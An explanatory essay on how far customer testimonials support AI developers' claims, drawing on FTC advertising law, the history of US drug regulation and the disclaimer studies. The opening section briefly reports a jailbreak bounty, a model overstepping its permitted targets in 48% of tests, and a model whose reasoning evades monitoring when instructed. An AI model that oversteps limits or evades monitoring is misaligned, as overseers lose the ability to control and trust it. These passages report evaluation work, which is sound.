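# Testimonials and Anecdotes as Evidence in AI Developers' Claims of Safety and Usefulness

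## What a testimonial can and cannot show

A testimonial is one person's or organisation's account of its experience with a product, which the seller uses to promote it. Sellers of medicines and diets have relied on testimonials for more than a century. AI developers now publish them too, usually in the post announcing a new model, next to test scores and links to long technical reports.

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains 14 quotations from customers who had tried the model before its release. One came from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. EAIWorld's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* identifies the speaker as Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer. Rodriguez said that in early testing the model "took on complex, long-horizon coding tasks with a level of autonomy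 and reliability" beyond previous benchmarks. Rodriguez also looked forward to a time when developers could give AI agents more ambitious work and "trust the results across the software lifecycle."

### Four kinds of claim

A reader can take several claims from those remarks, and they need very different evidence. The narrowest is an existence claim, that a result has happened at least once. In this case, the result is that the model handled a long and difficult coding task at GitHub largely by itself. A typicality claim is that users in general will get the result shown. Rodriguez did not make one outright, but called the model a step forward "for the developers GitHub serves", and a developer who reads that will probably expect something similar. A reader can also take away a causal claim, that the result came from the model and not from the skill of GitHub's engineers or the software they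 had built around it. Most claims about AI safety are absence claims, that a harm does not happen or is rare. The words "reliability" and "trust" suggest one here, that the model rarely or never makes a serious error that nobody catches.

One verified case is enough to show that a model can do something. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these later models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language a computer can check step by step. A customer's quotation is weaker evidence even for this kind of claim, because it reports a case without the records an outsider would need to check it.

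The same single case does not show whether the result was typical. To show that it was, GitHub would have to define a set of tasks and choose them without regard to how they turned out. It would also have to count every result, reporting how many tasks its testers set, what share the model finished, and how much of the finished work an engineer had to repair.

Causal claims need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic relays a report from Stripe, the payments company, that Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The two months is an estimate, unlike the measured day, because no team did the work. The comparison with manual work also doesn't show how long the job would have taken with an earlier Claude model or a rival's. The strongest evidence would come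 from randomly assigning similar jobs to people with and without the model.

Claims that a failure doesn't happen are the hardest to support from experience. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 sessions. A customer who runs 100 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake and truthfully reporting no trouble, but a million sessions would produce about 1,000 of them. Supporting such a claim therefore takes many trials and people who are looking for the failure. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, one customer describes a single design session in which the model politely held its ground against a bad idea, and concludes that such judgment "lets us trust it with less oversight." One session is weak evidence for that conclusion.

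One verified harm disproves the claim that the harm never happens, but no number of satisfied customers can prove that claim. Even a determined search can be inconclusive. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use Fable 5 as if it had no safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK government's AI Security Institute then made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests.

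### How a true story can mislead

Customers' quotations can give a false picture even when every customer is honest, most often because of how the quotations were selected.

Suppose 1,000 companies pilot an AI product and each measures its change in output. The average gain is 5%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the results are normally distributed. About two-thirds of the companies fall between a loss of 15% and a gain of 25%, and output falls at roughly 400 of them.

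The seller asks the five most successful companies for a quotation. In a normal distribution only five in a thousand lie more than 2.58 standard deviations above the average, which here means a gain above about 57%. The five best results sit, on average, about 2.85 standard deviations up, so their expected average gain is

5% + (2.85 × 20%) = 62%.

The five best performers would report gains of about 70%, 64%, 61%, 59% and 57%. Each quotation would be accurate but unrepresentative, since only about three of the thousand companies gained 60% or more. A hostile competitor could interview the five worst performers and just as truthfully publish an average loss of about 52%.

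The average gain among the five best companies depends more on the size of the pilot than on the quality of the product. With the same product, the five best would average about 45% in a pilot of 100 companies and about 75% in a pilot of 10,000. Even if the true average gain were zero, the five best of 1,000 would average 57%, so a seller with many customers can find some with impressive gains whether or not the product helps on average.

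Even an accurate average can mislead if real gains don't follow a bell curve. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most US advertising, illustrates this with a fictional diet shake in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The shake's users lose 15 pounds on average, but a few exceptional cases pull that figure up, and the median user loses 8.

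Selection can begin before anyone chooses a quotation. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) says that a small group of customers gets each new model some days before the public. It reports that not all of their feedback on Claude Opus 4.6 was glowing and that candid criticism shapes the final model, but it quotes no specific complaint. In the Fable 5 post, Anthropic calls the quotations "a selection". The FTC warns that surveying all buyers but inviting only the delighted ones to post public reviews may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the reviews substantially more positive.

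Some of the improvement described in a testimonial would have happened anyway. People tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and many ailments then ease without treatment. Early testers of AI similarly begin with problems they have already failed to solve. A developer at bolt.new, whose product builds web applications from written requests, had a bug that the previous Claude model failed to fix in at least five attempts. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on the first try, finding eight searches running at once and other queries bypassing a rate limit.

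That detail makes the existence claim convincing. The comparison is less convincing, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the old model had a 20% chance of solving such a bug on each attempt. It would fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and its sixth attempt would still have a 20% chance of success. A fairer test would give both models several new attempts at the same bugs.

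Something other than the product may also have contributed to the result a testimonial describes. The FTC gives the example of a dieter who drank a seller's diet shakes, ate only raw vegetables, exercised for six hours a day and lost 110 pounds in six months. Even if the dieter's account is accurate, the seller still needs evidence that the shakes contributed to the weight loss.

Expectation also affects what people notice. Patients who take an inert pill sometimes report feeling better because they expected to, a response known as the placebo effect. Similarly, a tester who has been waiting for a better model may see improvements because they expect them. Alexandre Pesant, engineering lead at the app-building company Lovable, told Anthropic that early access is "a bit like Christmas". Lovable's engineers run benchmarks, but they also do "vibe checks", as they call them, building things with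 the model to feel where it is stronger. Testers at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another.

Blinding is a stronger precaution because it keeps judges from knowing which product they are judging, so their expectations about it can't sway them. One customer in the Fable 5 post reported a blind review in which its lawyers found that the model's contract edits "matched or beat our current model every time." But the customer did not say how many contracts the lawyers reviewed, and "every time" is much weaker evidence if they reviewed four than if they reviewed 400.

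Testimonials also tend to leave out people who gave up. In another of the FTC's examples, an advertisement truthfully discloses that people who stay on a diet programme for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only one in five of those who start it stays that long. If the rest lost nothing, the average for everyone who joined would be 7 pounds. Early users of AI models can drop out in the same way, and a company that tries a model for two days and goes back to its old one is unlikely to be quoted at launch.

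The last problem is that the speaker may have a tie to the seller. The FTC calls a tie a "material connection" if it could affect how much the audience believes the endorser, and its examples include payment, free products and early access. The seller must disclose such a tie if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. Anthropic does disclose that its quoted customers had early access. Other ties are less obvious. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor, which makes a coding tool, "an unusually neutral judge" because the tool supports every major model as well as Cursor's own. Cursor probably does have less reason than most to favour one supplier, but it sells a product that runs partly on Claude and has received Claude models before their public release, so "neutral" seems too strong.

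### What makes an advertisement deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main American law on misleading advertising, prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the test in the FTC's policy statement (FTC, 1983), which it later restated (FTC, 2016), an advertisement is deceptive if a representation or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct. The agency need not show that the advertisement fooled anyone. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so it judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. It generally treats claims about health and safety as material.

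The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which is what a reasonable audience takes from the whole ad, whatever its literal words. One court wrote that the agency examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." The label of the mouthwash Listerine once carried a line about killing germs by the million directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the maker, by placing the two lines together, had conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. A page of accurate customer stories can mislead in the same way, especially because the FTC presumes that a story about a key feature implies typical results.

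A seller that uses a customer's testimonial in an advertisement needs the same substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making a claim, as if it had made the claim itself. The FTC treats testimonials and endorsements identically, and a film critic's review becomes an endorsement once the producer prints an excerpt in an advertisement. For health and other technical claims, the seller needs what the FTC calls competent and reliable scientific evidence. According to the Guides, "Consumer endorsements themselves are not competent and reliable scientific evidence."

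Business customers may face a further demand. The FTC would treat the president of a cleaning company who recommends a cleanser as an expert, whose praise must rest on a real exercise of that expertise. A software executive who recommends a coding model looks much the same. (The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, so the agency would still have to prove a violation of section 5 itself.)

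Puffery is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously, and the FTC generally does not act against it. "We're loving Claude Opus 5", from one customer in that model's launch post, is an example. But context can make vague praise more than puffery. When the seller of a television antenna defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery, the FTC answered that, amid grossly exaggerated claims about the product, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna outperformed others.

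In Anthropic's post on Opus 5, Lovable says the model did 22% better than Opus 4.7 on its hardest coding tasks and varied far less from run to run. The quotation ends with "Reliable results, build after build." A reader could reasonably take the whole quotation as a factual claim about how often the product fails, although the last line might pass as a slogan on its own.

### Systematic evaluation

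Systematic evaluation, the alternative to collecting stories, uses a method fixed in advance, a defined sample and a count of all the results. Examples include benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), clinical trials and audits. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor. Unlike a set of customer quotations, such a score takes the failures into account.

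Most scores in that page's table come from the highest effort setting, at which a model does the most work on each problem, but everyday users may choose a lower one. On one cybersecurity benchmark in the same table, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, which makes the ranking hard to interpret.

Some testimonials report test results. Five of the 14 quotations in the Fable 5 post cite a score or ranking on a particular benchmark or test suite. Those customers may well have tested the model carefully, but Anthropic chose which of their results to print, and readers cannot inspect the tests that are private.

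A developer usually refers readers to a system card for the methods behind its scores. This is a report, published with a model, on its capabilities, tests and risks, and it can contain findings that no customer would volunteer. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* prints praise from named customers beside the results of a test of whether models overstep their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. When tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also discloses in the post that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and refers readers to the system card for details. It found this by instructing the model to evade monitoring, which a customer would not ordinarily try during a few days of early access.

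## From patent medicines to a legal demand for proof, 1906 to 1973

In the nineteenth century, Americans could buy patent medicines without seeing a doctor. These were branded remedies whose ingredients the makers usually kept secret. Sellers advertised them heavily in newspapers, and the advertisements often printed letters from grateful users. A typical writer reported having an illness that doctors had failed to cure, taking a few bottles of the remedy and recovering fully. No federal law required sellers to have better evidence.

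In 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act, which prohibited shipping misbranded drugs between states. A drug was misbranded if its package or label carried a statement that was "false or misleading in any particular." Labels also had to disclose alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs. But the Act did not cover newspaper advertisements, where many of the letters appeared. Nobody needed permission to put a medicine on sale, so the government could only prosecute the seller or seize the goods afterwards.

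Prosecutors at first used the Act against false promises of cures. In nearly 30 cases the sellers pleaded guilty or did not contest a seizure. One of them had sold Gowan's Pneumonia Cure as a food for the lungs that "quickly effects a permanent cure." Then the government charged the seller of Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, a set of remedies that included "Cancerine" tablets. The indictment alleged that Johnson knew the products were worthless. Johnson's lawyers answered that a claim that a medicine will work is a forecast, and therefore an opinion. They also argued that rival schools of medicine disagreed about what drugs could do.

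Johnson won six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court (*United States v. Johnson*, 1911). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that the ban on false statements covered only a drug's identity, roughly what was in the bottle. He doubted that Congress had wanted to make sellers "answerable for mistaken praise" or to set standards in "regions where opinions are far apart."

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented. He agreed that the law should not police real differences of medical opinion, but pointed out that some claims about cures were "downright falsehoods" that no school of medicine would defend. On the majority's reading, someone could knowingly sell inert tablets as a "Cancer Cure" without breaking the law. Hughes had the better argument, because experts' disagreement about many drugs does not make every claim about a drug a matter of opinion.

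### Why grateful letters protected sellers

Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which extended the definition of misbranding to "false and fraudulent" statements about a drug's curative effects. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), after the government had moved to seize a remedy called Eckman's Alterative. But the word "fraudulent" meant the government had to prove both that a claim was false and that the seller intended to deceive.

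That second requirement made testimonials useful in court as well as in advertising. Suppose 10,000 people with colds buy a worthless tonic. Nearly all recover within a couple of weeks, as they would have anyway. If one in 100 writes to thank the seller, the seller has 100 sincere letters. The letters are very poor evidence that the tonic works, but fairly good evidence that the seller believes it does. A prosecutor could use chemists and doctors to prove that the tonic was useless and still lose, because the seller could show the jury the letters.

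The amendment also gave sellers a reason not to test their products. A careful trial that found no effect would have given prosecutors the proof they needed that the seller knew the claims were false, so it was safer to keep collecting testimonial letters.

### The laws of 1938

Congress changed the law on both drugs and advertising in 1938. The year before, about 100 people had died after taking a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that its maker had mixed with a poisonous solvent. Under the new Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug and show that it was safe. The application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. The Act also dropped the requirement to prove intent, so a false claim on a label was illegal even if the seller believed it.

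The Wheeler-Lea Act of the same year did something similar for advertising. Until then, the FTC could act only against unfair methods of competition, and in a 1931 case about an obesity remedy, the Supreme Court had held that this required the agency to show harm to competitors. Congress now added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to section 5 of the FTC Act, so harm to consumers was enough. The Wheeler-Lea Act also prohibited false advertisements for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. The FTC could order a seller to stop a misleading advertisement without proving that the seller knew it was misleading.

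Sincerity was no longer a defence under either law, but the government still had to show that a claim was false or misleading. That could be difficult if nobody had tested the product properly. A manufacturer now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked.

Lutrexin, the drug at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), went on the market under these rules. Its maker, Hynson, recommended it for premature labour, threatened and repeated miscarriage, and painful periods. The FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify its claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. But the FDA could judge the application only on safety, so it let the application take effect in 1953.

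### Proof of effectiveness before sale

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, and several medical professors criticised the evidence behind drugs at the hearings. A federal district court in Delaware recounts their testimony in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). Charles May, a paediatrician, called it a fallacy to expect the truth from "a collection of impressions", an approach that had left doctors with complete faith in leeches for hundreds of years. He added that high sales after vigorous promotion did not show that a drug was useful.

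Louis Goodman, co-author of a leading pharmacology textbook, complained that even the best companies sent the FDA a "welter of anecdotal case reports and uncontrolled clinical studies." Harry Dowling, who headed a university department of medicine, said researchers should compare groups of patients to make sure an improvement came from the drug and not from chance. He said they should also use double-blinding, in which neither patients nor investigators know who is getting which treatment.

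The industry accepted much of this. Eugene Beesley, the president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the manufacturers' association, supported requiring substantial evidence of a new drug's effects before it could be sold. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, then increased pressure for a stronger law. The problem with thalidomide was its safety, but the amendments Congress passed in 1962 also covered effectiveness.

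Since 1962, the FDA has had to refuse a new drug unless there is "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations," by qualified experts. Those experts must be able to fairly and responsibly conclude from the studies that the drug works as labelled. The FDA must also approve each application before the drug can be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object.

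The definition allows for disagreement among experts. The Senate committee considered requiring that most experts support a claim, but decided against it because experts so often differ about drugs. Support from a minority of experts could therefore be enough, but any expert support, even from a majority, had to rest on sound studies.

In May 1970 the FDA issued a rule on what makes a study adequate and well controlled, after a court had struck down the first version because the agency had not invited comments. The current version, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126), defines the purpose of a clinical study as separating a drug's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, the placebo effect and biased observation.

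Under the 1970 rule, researchers had to state the study's objective, choose suitable patients, assign them to groups in a way that minimised bias, and explain how they measured and analysed the results. They also had to compare the drug with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or well-documented past cases. Past cases were acceptable mainly for diseases with a predictable course. If nearly every patient with a disease has died, for instance, a series of recoveries can be convincing even without an untreated group.

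The FDA will not consider "isolated case reports," "random experience," or reports that lack the details needed for scientific evaluation. A careful study without a control group can support the findings of controlled studies but cannot replace them. The rule, as FindLaw reprints it with the *Hynson* decision, adds that such studies "may yield valuable data regarding safety." This makes sense when they find a harm, since a few well-documented cases of liver failure can reveal a danger that a small trial missed.

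### The review of drugs already on sale

The new standard also applied to older drugs, after a two-year grace period. The FDA had allowed 9,457 applications to take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council to review them. The FDA invited 237 companies to send their best evidence, and thirty panels of six experts each spent two years examining the companies' products.

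The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims, roughly four per drug. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, they found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs, about 11%, were effective for every use their makers claimed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, they judged about 7% of the drugs ineffective, or ineffective as a fixed combination of ingredients. Most drugs received intermediate verdicts, such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective", or had good evidence for only some of their uses.

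Doctors had prescribed these drugs for years, and presumably many of their patients had been satisfied, but that experience had not been enough to distinguish the 434 drugs from the rest.

### The case for clinical experience

The drug company Upjohn made the strongest case that such experience should count. It sold Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin, which the FDA ordered off the market in 1969 along with several similar products. In the Sixth Circuit's *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the company argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and had prescribed more than 750 million doses since 1957. These doctors' judgement should be worth more than a letter from someone who had bought a tonic, because they were trained, could see how their patients did, and could switch to another drug if Panalba failed.

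The manufacturers' association argued more broadly that a drug should be allowed to stay on sale if a substantial number of experts believed in it, even if most did not. It also wanted a lower standard of proof, based partly on clinical experience, for drugs from before 1962, saying that testing them all would be wasteful and that there were too few qualified investigators.

The Sixth Circuit held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence "standing alone." It noted that medicine had abandoned many remedies doctors once favoured, and quoted the British scientist Austin Bradford Hill's remark about traditional treatments that there was "no magical safety in numbers." Thirty experts on the review panels had unanimously found the drugs ineffective as fixed combinations. Upjohn submitted 54 documents in reply, many of them testimonials, but the FDA found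 only three partially controlled studies among them.

Upjohn still needed to compare the combination with its separate ingredients, no matter how many doses doctors had prescribed. Novobiocin could cause rashes and liver disorders, so even an effective combination would have been a bad choice if tetracycline alone worked as well.

The 23,000 doctors also did not judge independently. Senate hearings had indicated that manufacturers spent $5,000 a year per doctor on sales visits, free samples and other promotion. Kefauver and four other senators warned that a harmless but useless drug could injure patients, because doctors would usually prescribe it in place of an older drug that worked.

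The association's argument about cost was stronger. The FDA responded in part by giving companies time to run new studies and by allowing waivers of particular requirements. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the rule, finding that Congress had not intended a double standard for old and new drugs.

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in Hynson's case. In defence of Lutrexin, the company had sent the review panel a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It also relied on doctors' testimony and the existing literature to argue that experts generally recognised the drug as effective. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that the hearings behind the 1962 law showed a concern that physicians' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous." The Court held that agreement among experts counts only if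 it rests on substantial evidence, so Hynson could not use doctors' opinions in place of controlled studies.

The Court also allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to a company that plainly had no such studies. Hynson still got its hearing because a majority of the justices thought its submission justified one. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with that result but doubted whether the FDA's procedure was lawful. He accepted that Congress had ruled out anecdotes and doctors' beliefs as decisive proof. But he wrote that the public also has an interest in keeping drugs that work, and that Lutrexin had two decades of use and considerable clinical data behind it. A strict standard can remove a useful drug from the market if nobody pays for the trials needed to keep it there.

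### A reasonable basis for advertising

The FTC took a different approach because it does not approve advertisements before they run. Its most important case on proof concerned Un-Burn, a Pfizer product. According to Armstrong's *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, Pfizer claimed that Un-Burn would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC argued that the company lacked a scientific basis for its claims.

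In its 1972 Pfizer decision, the FTC ruled that an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the product turns out to work. The agency no longer had to prove that a claim was false, because it could ask the seller what evidence it had when the advertisement ran. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the standard.

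A reasonable basis can mean a controlled trial or something much simpler. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors that determine how much proof a claim needs:

- The type of claim matters because the evidence has to match it. A claim that a cream numbs nerves needs evidence about numbness, and a survey showing that people like the cream would not do.
- The type of product matters because buyers can judge some things for themselves. Anyone can tell whether a soap smells pleasant, but few people can tell whether a medicine cured them.
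- The benefits of a truthful claim count in favour of a lower standard. If the claim is true, buyers gain from hearing it, and a demand for too much proof could keep useful information from them.
- The ease of developing proof also matters. A company can test a sunburn product on volunteers in a few days, so it has little excuse for not doing so. Showing that a food prevents a disease over 20 years is much harder.
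- The consequences of a false claim can raise the standard. A poor stain remover wastes a few dollars, but a useless cancer remedy may lead someone to put off treatment that works.
- The last factor is how much proof experts in the field would consider reasonable. Advertisers therefore cannot rely on testimonials where the relevant experts would insist on controlled studies.

These factors can conflict. Proof may be very expensive for a claim that would be dangerous if false, and the list has no formula for weighing the cost against the danger. Approval before sale avoids some of that uncertainty, because a drug maker knows in advance that it needs controlled studies. But patients may have to wait for a drug that works. Under the FTC's approach, a good product can reach buyers sooner, but a bad claim can also circulate until the agency investigates it.

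## The rise and fall of "results not typical", 1972 to 2009

In 1972, the FTC ruled in Pfizer that advertisers must have evidence for their objective claims. The same year, it proposed its first Endorsement Guides, which dealt with the harder question of what an advertiser claims when it prints a customer's story. If a diet company quotes someone who truthfully reports losing 60 pounds, it could be claiming only that this happened once, or also that the result is typical.

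According to the FTC's 2008 notice *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, the agency decided in 1975 that people take a story about how well a product works as a claim about its typical performance, so an advertiser with an unusual example should disclose the results typical users got. The FTC asked for more comments before making this part of the Guides final, and in January 1980 it adopted a more lenient version.

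The 1980 Guides still treated a customer's experience with a key feature of a product as a claim about what customers generally achieve. But an advertiser without evidence for that claim could now choose between two disclosures. It could disclose the generally expected performance, meaning the result most users could expect in the circumstances shown, or "the limited applicability of the endorser's experience", which in practice meant telling readers that the result was unusual. Only the first required data on ordinary customers.

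The FTC wrote in 1980 that a disclaimer alone would probably not stop readers from thinking a result was typical, but it was not prepared to say that every disclaimer would fail. Using a disclaimer became a safe harbour, a step that protected an advertiser from FTC action. Disclaimers had to be clear and conspicuous, but the Guides set no wording or type size, and advertisers settled on short phrases such as "results not typical" and "results may vary".

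### Diet companies and the typical customer

The FTC read testimonials the same way in individual cases. In 1977 it found that stories from people who had lost a lot of weight implied that very large losses were typical. In 1984 it reached a similar conclusion about testimonials from drivers who praised the fuel savings from an engine attachment.

The FTC then turned to the biggest diet companies. In March 1993 it disclosed that it was investigating success claims by five of them, including Weight Watchers, Nutri/System and Jenny Craig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Weight-Loss Companies Are Probed*. The industry had annual sales of between $2 billion and $5 billion.

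Litigation against Jenny Craig began that September. The FTC challenged the company's evidence about how much weight its customers lost and how well they kept it off, and some of its price claims. The proposed settlement in the Federal Register (1997) required Jenny Craig to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for any claim about its customers' success. It also specified what evidence would support a claim that a weight loss was typical of everyone in the programme.

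The terms for testimonials were easier to meet. According to the FTC, Jenny Craig could use stories that reflected its customers' general results, disclose the results customers could generally expect, or make clear that the results shown were not typical. The FTC's final order (1998) required on-screen disclosures to be large enough and stay up long enough for an ordinary viewer to read and understand them.

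The FTC reached a similar settlement with Weight Watchers. When the company used an unusual success story, it had to disclose how participants generally did or tell dieters not to expect similar results. Claims about keeping weight off also had to include the sentence "For many dieters, weight loss is temporary." The commissioners approved the settlement two to one. Mary Azcuenaga dissented because she saw no reason to believe the company had broken the law.

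Under these settlements, a company needed scientific evidence to write "our customers typically lose 60 pounds" but only a disclaimer to quote one customer who had lost 60 pounds, even if readers took the same message from both advertisements.

The FTC later complained that advertisers often buried the disclaimer in a footnote or flashed it on the screen too quickly for anyone to read. The usual phrases also didn't indicate how unusual a result was. "Results not typical" would be true whether one customer in three did as well or one in 10,000.

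### Testing the disclaimer

*The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003) tested for the FTC whether a clearer disclaimer would work, using promotional material for a dietary supplement called Vitamin O. An FTC investigation of this kind of advertising had prompted the research.

They recruited 200 people in seven shopping malls around the country. All used dietary supplements and had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain. Half were women, and 80% were 60 or older, the seller's main target age group.

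Everyone read a one-page letter that called the product "astonishing" but named no illness. One group of 34 people saw nothing else. The other five groups also read a three-page booklet of 18 testimonials about breathing, energy and pain. One of those groups, again of 34 people, got a booklet with no disclaimer. Each of the remaining four groups, of 29 to 35 people, got a booklet with a different disclaimer at the bottom of every page, in a box and in bold 14-point type:

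- The short disclaimer was a notice that the testimonials "do not imply that similar results will happen" to the reader.
- The long disclaimer added that the company was not recommending any supplement as a drug and made no medical claims for its products.
- The "few people" disclaimer explained that the testimonials came from a few people, and continued: "You are not likely to have similar results."
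- The "doesn't prove" disclaimer began "These testimonials do not prove our product works" and told readers not to expect similar results.

Hastak and Mazis first asked an open question about the material's main message. Of the 132 people whose booklet had a disclaimer, only one mentioned it. They then asked whether the material claimed or implied certain benefits, including three it never mentioned, such as less hair loss. Anyone who saw a claim about breathing, energy or pain also estimated how many people who tried the product would benefit in that way. Answers could range from "all" to "none", and the researchers counted "about half" or more as a belief that the benefit was typical.

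Some people will say that a supplement boosts energy whatever its advertisement contains. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the percentage who gave the same answer after reading only the letter, which had no testimonials. For example, 70.6% of those who read the booklet without a disclaimer thought the product would increase energy for at least half of its users, compared with 29.4% of those who read only the letter. The difference, 41.2 percentage points, is an estimate of what the testimonials added. The table gives the adjusted figures for all three benefits.

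| Disclaimer in the booklet | Breathing | Energy | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 41.2% | 67.6% |
| Short | 58.8% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| Long | 64.0% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| "Few people" | 62.5% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| "Doesn't prove" | 58.8% | 44.1% | 55.8% |

Even with a disclaimer, between 44.1% and 70.5% of participants thought the product worked for at least half of its users. None of the disclaimers reduced that share by a statistically significant amount. For energy, the share was higher in all four groups that saw a disclaimer than in the group that saw none, though this was probably due to chance.

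Many people had not taken in the disclaimer. When the researchers asked whether the booklet contained one, 72% of those with the long disclaimer said yes, compared with 29% to 46% in the other groups. Between 27% and 48% could correctly describe what it said. But noticing the disclaimer did not seem to help much, since the group that remembered its disclaimer best also had the highest figures in the table.

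Hastak and Mazis noted that the groups were small enough to hide real differences between them, that younger people might read testimonials differently, and that results for one supplement might not apply to other products. An advertisement with two or three testimonials might also make a weaker impression than one with eighteen.

The experiment's main limitation is the small size of its groups. For pain, the "doesn't prove" disclaimer was associated with a drop of about 12 points, from 67.6% to 55.8%. With 34 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points either way, so the disclaimer could have reduced the share by as much as 33 points or had no effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that disclaimers have no effect, but much better evidence that they leave many people with the wrong impression. Under FTC policy, an advertisement is deceptive if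 it misleads even a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

### Disclosing the average instead

Hastak and Mazis then ran a larger study for the FTC, using advertisements for a weight-loss programme, a cholesterol-lowering supplement and a business opportunity. This time the testimonials contained numbers. The researchers also tested a different kind of disclosure, which gave the average user's result.

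In one version of the diet advertisement, customers claimed to have lost between 48 and 72 pounds. The FTC reports that, after a similar adjustment, 32.7% of readers thought the advertisement conveyed that at least half of new users would lose 48 pounds or more. The figure was 19.5% with the "few people" disclaimer, which may have helped somewhat. It fell almost to zero when the advertisement disclosed that the average user lost 10 pounds. Before adjustment, the figure with that disclosure was 3.23%, compared with 3.13% among people who read an advertisement with no numbers.

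In the cholesterol advertisement, customers reported drops of 30 to 90 points. The advertisement carried the short disclaimer "Results not typical", but 50.8% of readers still thought at least half of new users would see a drop of 30 points or more.

Disclosing the average stopped most people from believing the extreme claims, but many still expected too much. Taha and Petrocelli (2020), in *Advertising Opinions*, note that 42% of the people in the same study who read both the claims of 48 to 72 pounds and the 10-pound average still believed new users could expect to lose at least 20 pounds, twice the average.

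### The argument over repeal

In January 2007 the FTC published both studies and asked whether it should withdraw the safe harbour. It proposed doing so in November 2008. Some commenters wanted it to go further. Attorneys general from 33 states and territories argued that testimonials should reflect typical experience, because even disclosing typical results beside an unusual story would not eliminate the deception.

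Most of the advertising industry wanted to keep the disclaimer. Trade associations argued that the two studies were too narrow to justify a general rule. The researchers had tested only four print advertisements, three of them for supplements or weight-loss programmes, and most people in the 2003 study were over 60. The FTC replied that nobody had offered evidence that other products or media would give different results. It added that people can look at a printed page for as long as they like, so they are, if anything, more likely to notice a disclaimer in print than on television.

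That answer was incomplete, because the FTC had proposed the change, and Hastak and Mazis had warned that other products might give different results. But the agency already had findings from its own cases involving engine attachments and brakes, and the larger study had reached similar results with three products.

Two trade groups submitted reports by Thomas Maronick, a marketing professor, who raised more technical objections. He pointed out that interviewers in the larger study had told people to read the advertisement carefully, which could have made them more likely to notice the performance claims. The FTC answered that careful reading should also have made them more likely to notice the disclaimers. Maronick also objected to counting "about half" as typical. The FTC thought that counting it fit the ordinary meaning of a generally expected result, and said that even by Maronick's count,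 a substantial share of readers would have been misled.

#### Do readers already know?

Another argument was that people can judge testimonials without help. Kelley Drye & Warren, a law firm representing advertisers, had held two focus groups in 2007. Participants said that advertisers show their best cases and that their own results would depend on many things. They found "results not typical" familiar and easy to understand, while longer disclosures often confused them. The FTC gave these findings little weight because one or two people can dominate a group discussion, and people don't normally encounter advertisements that way.

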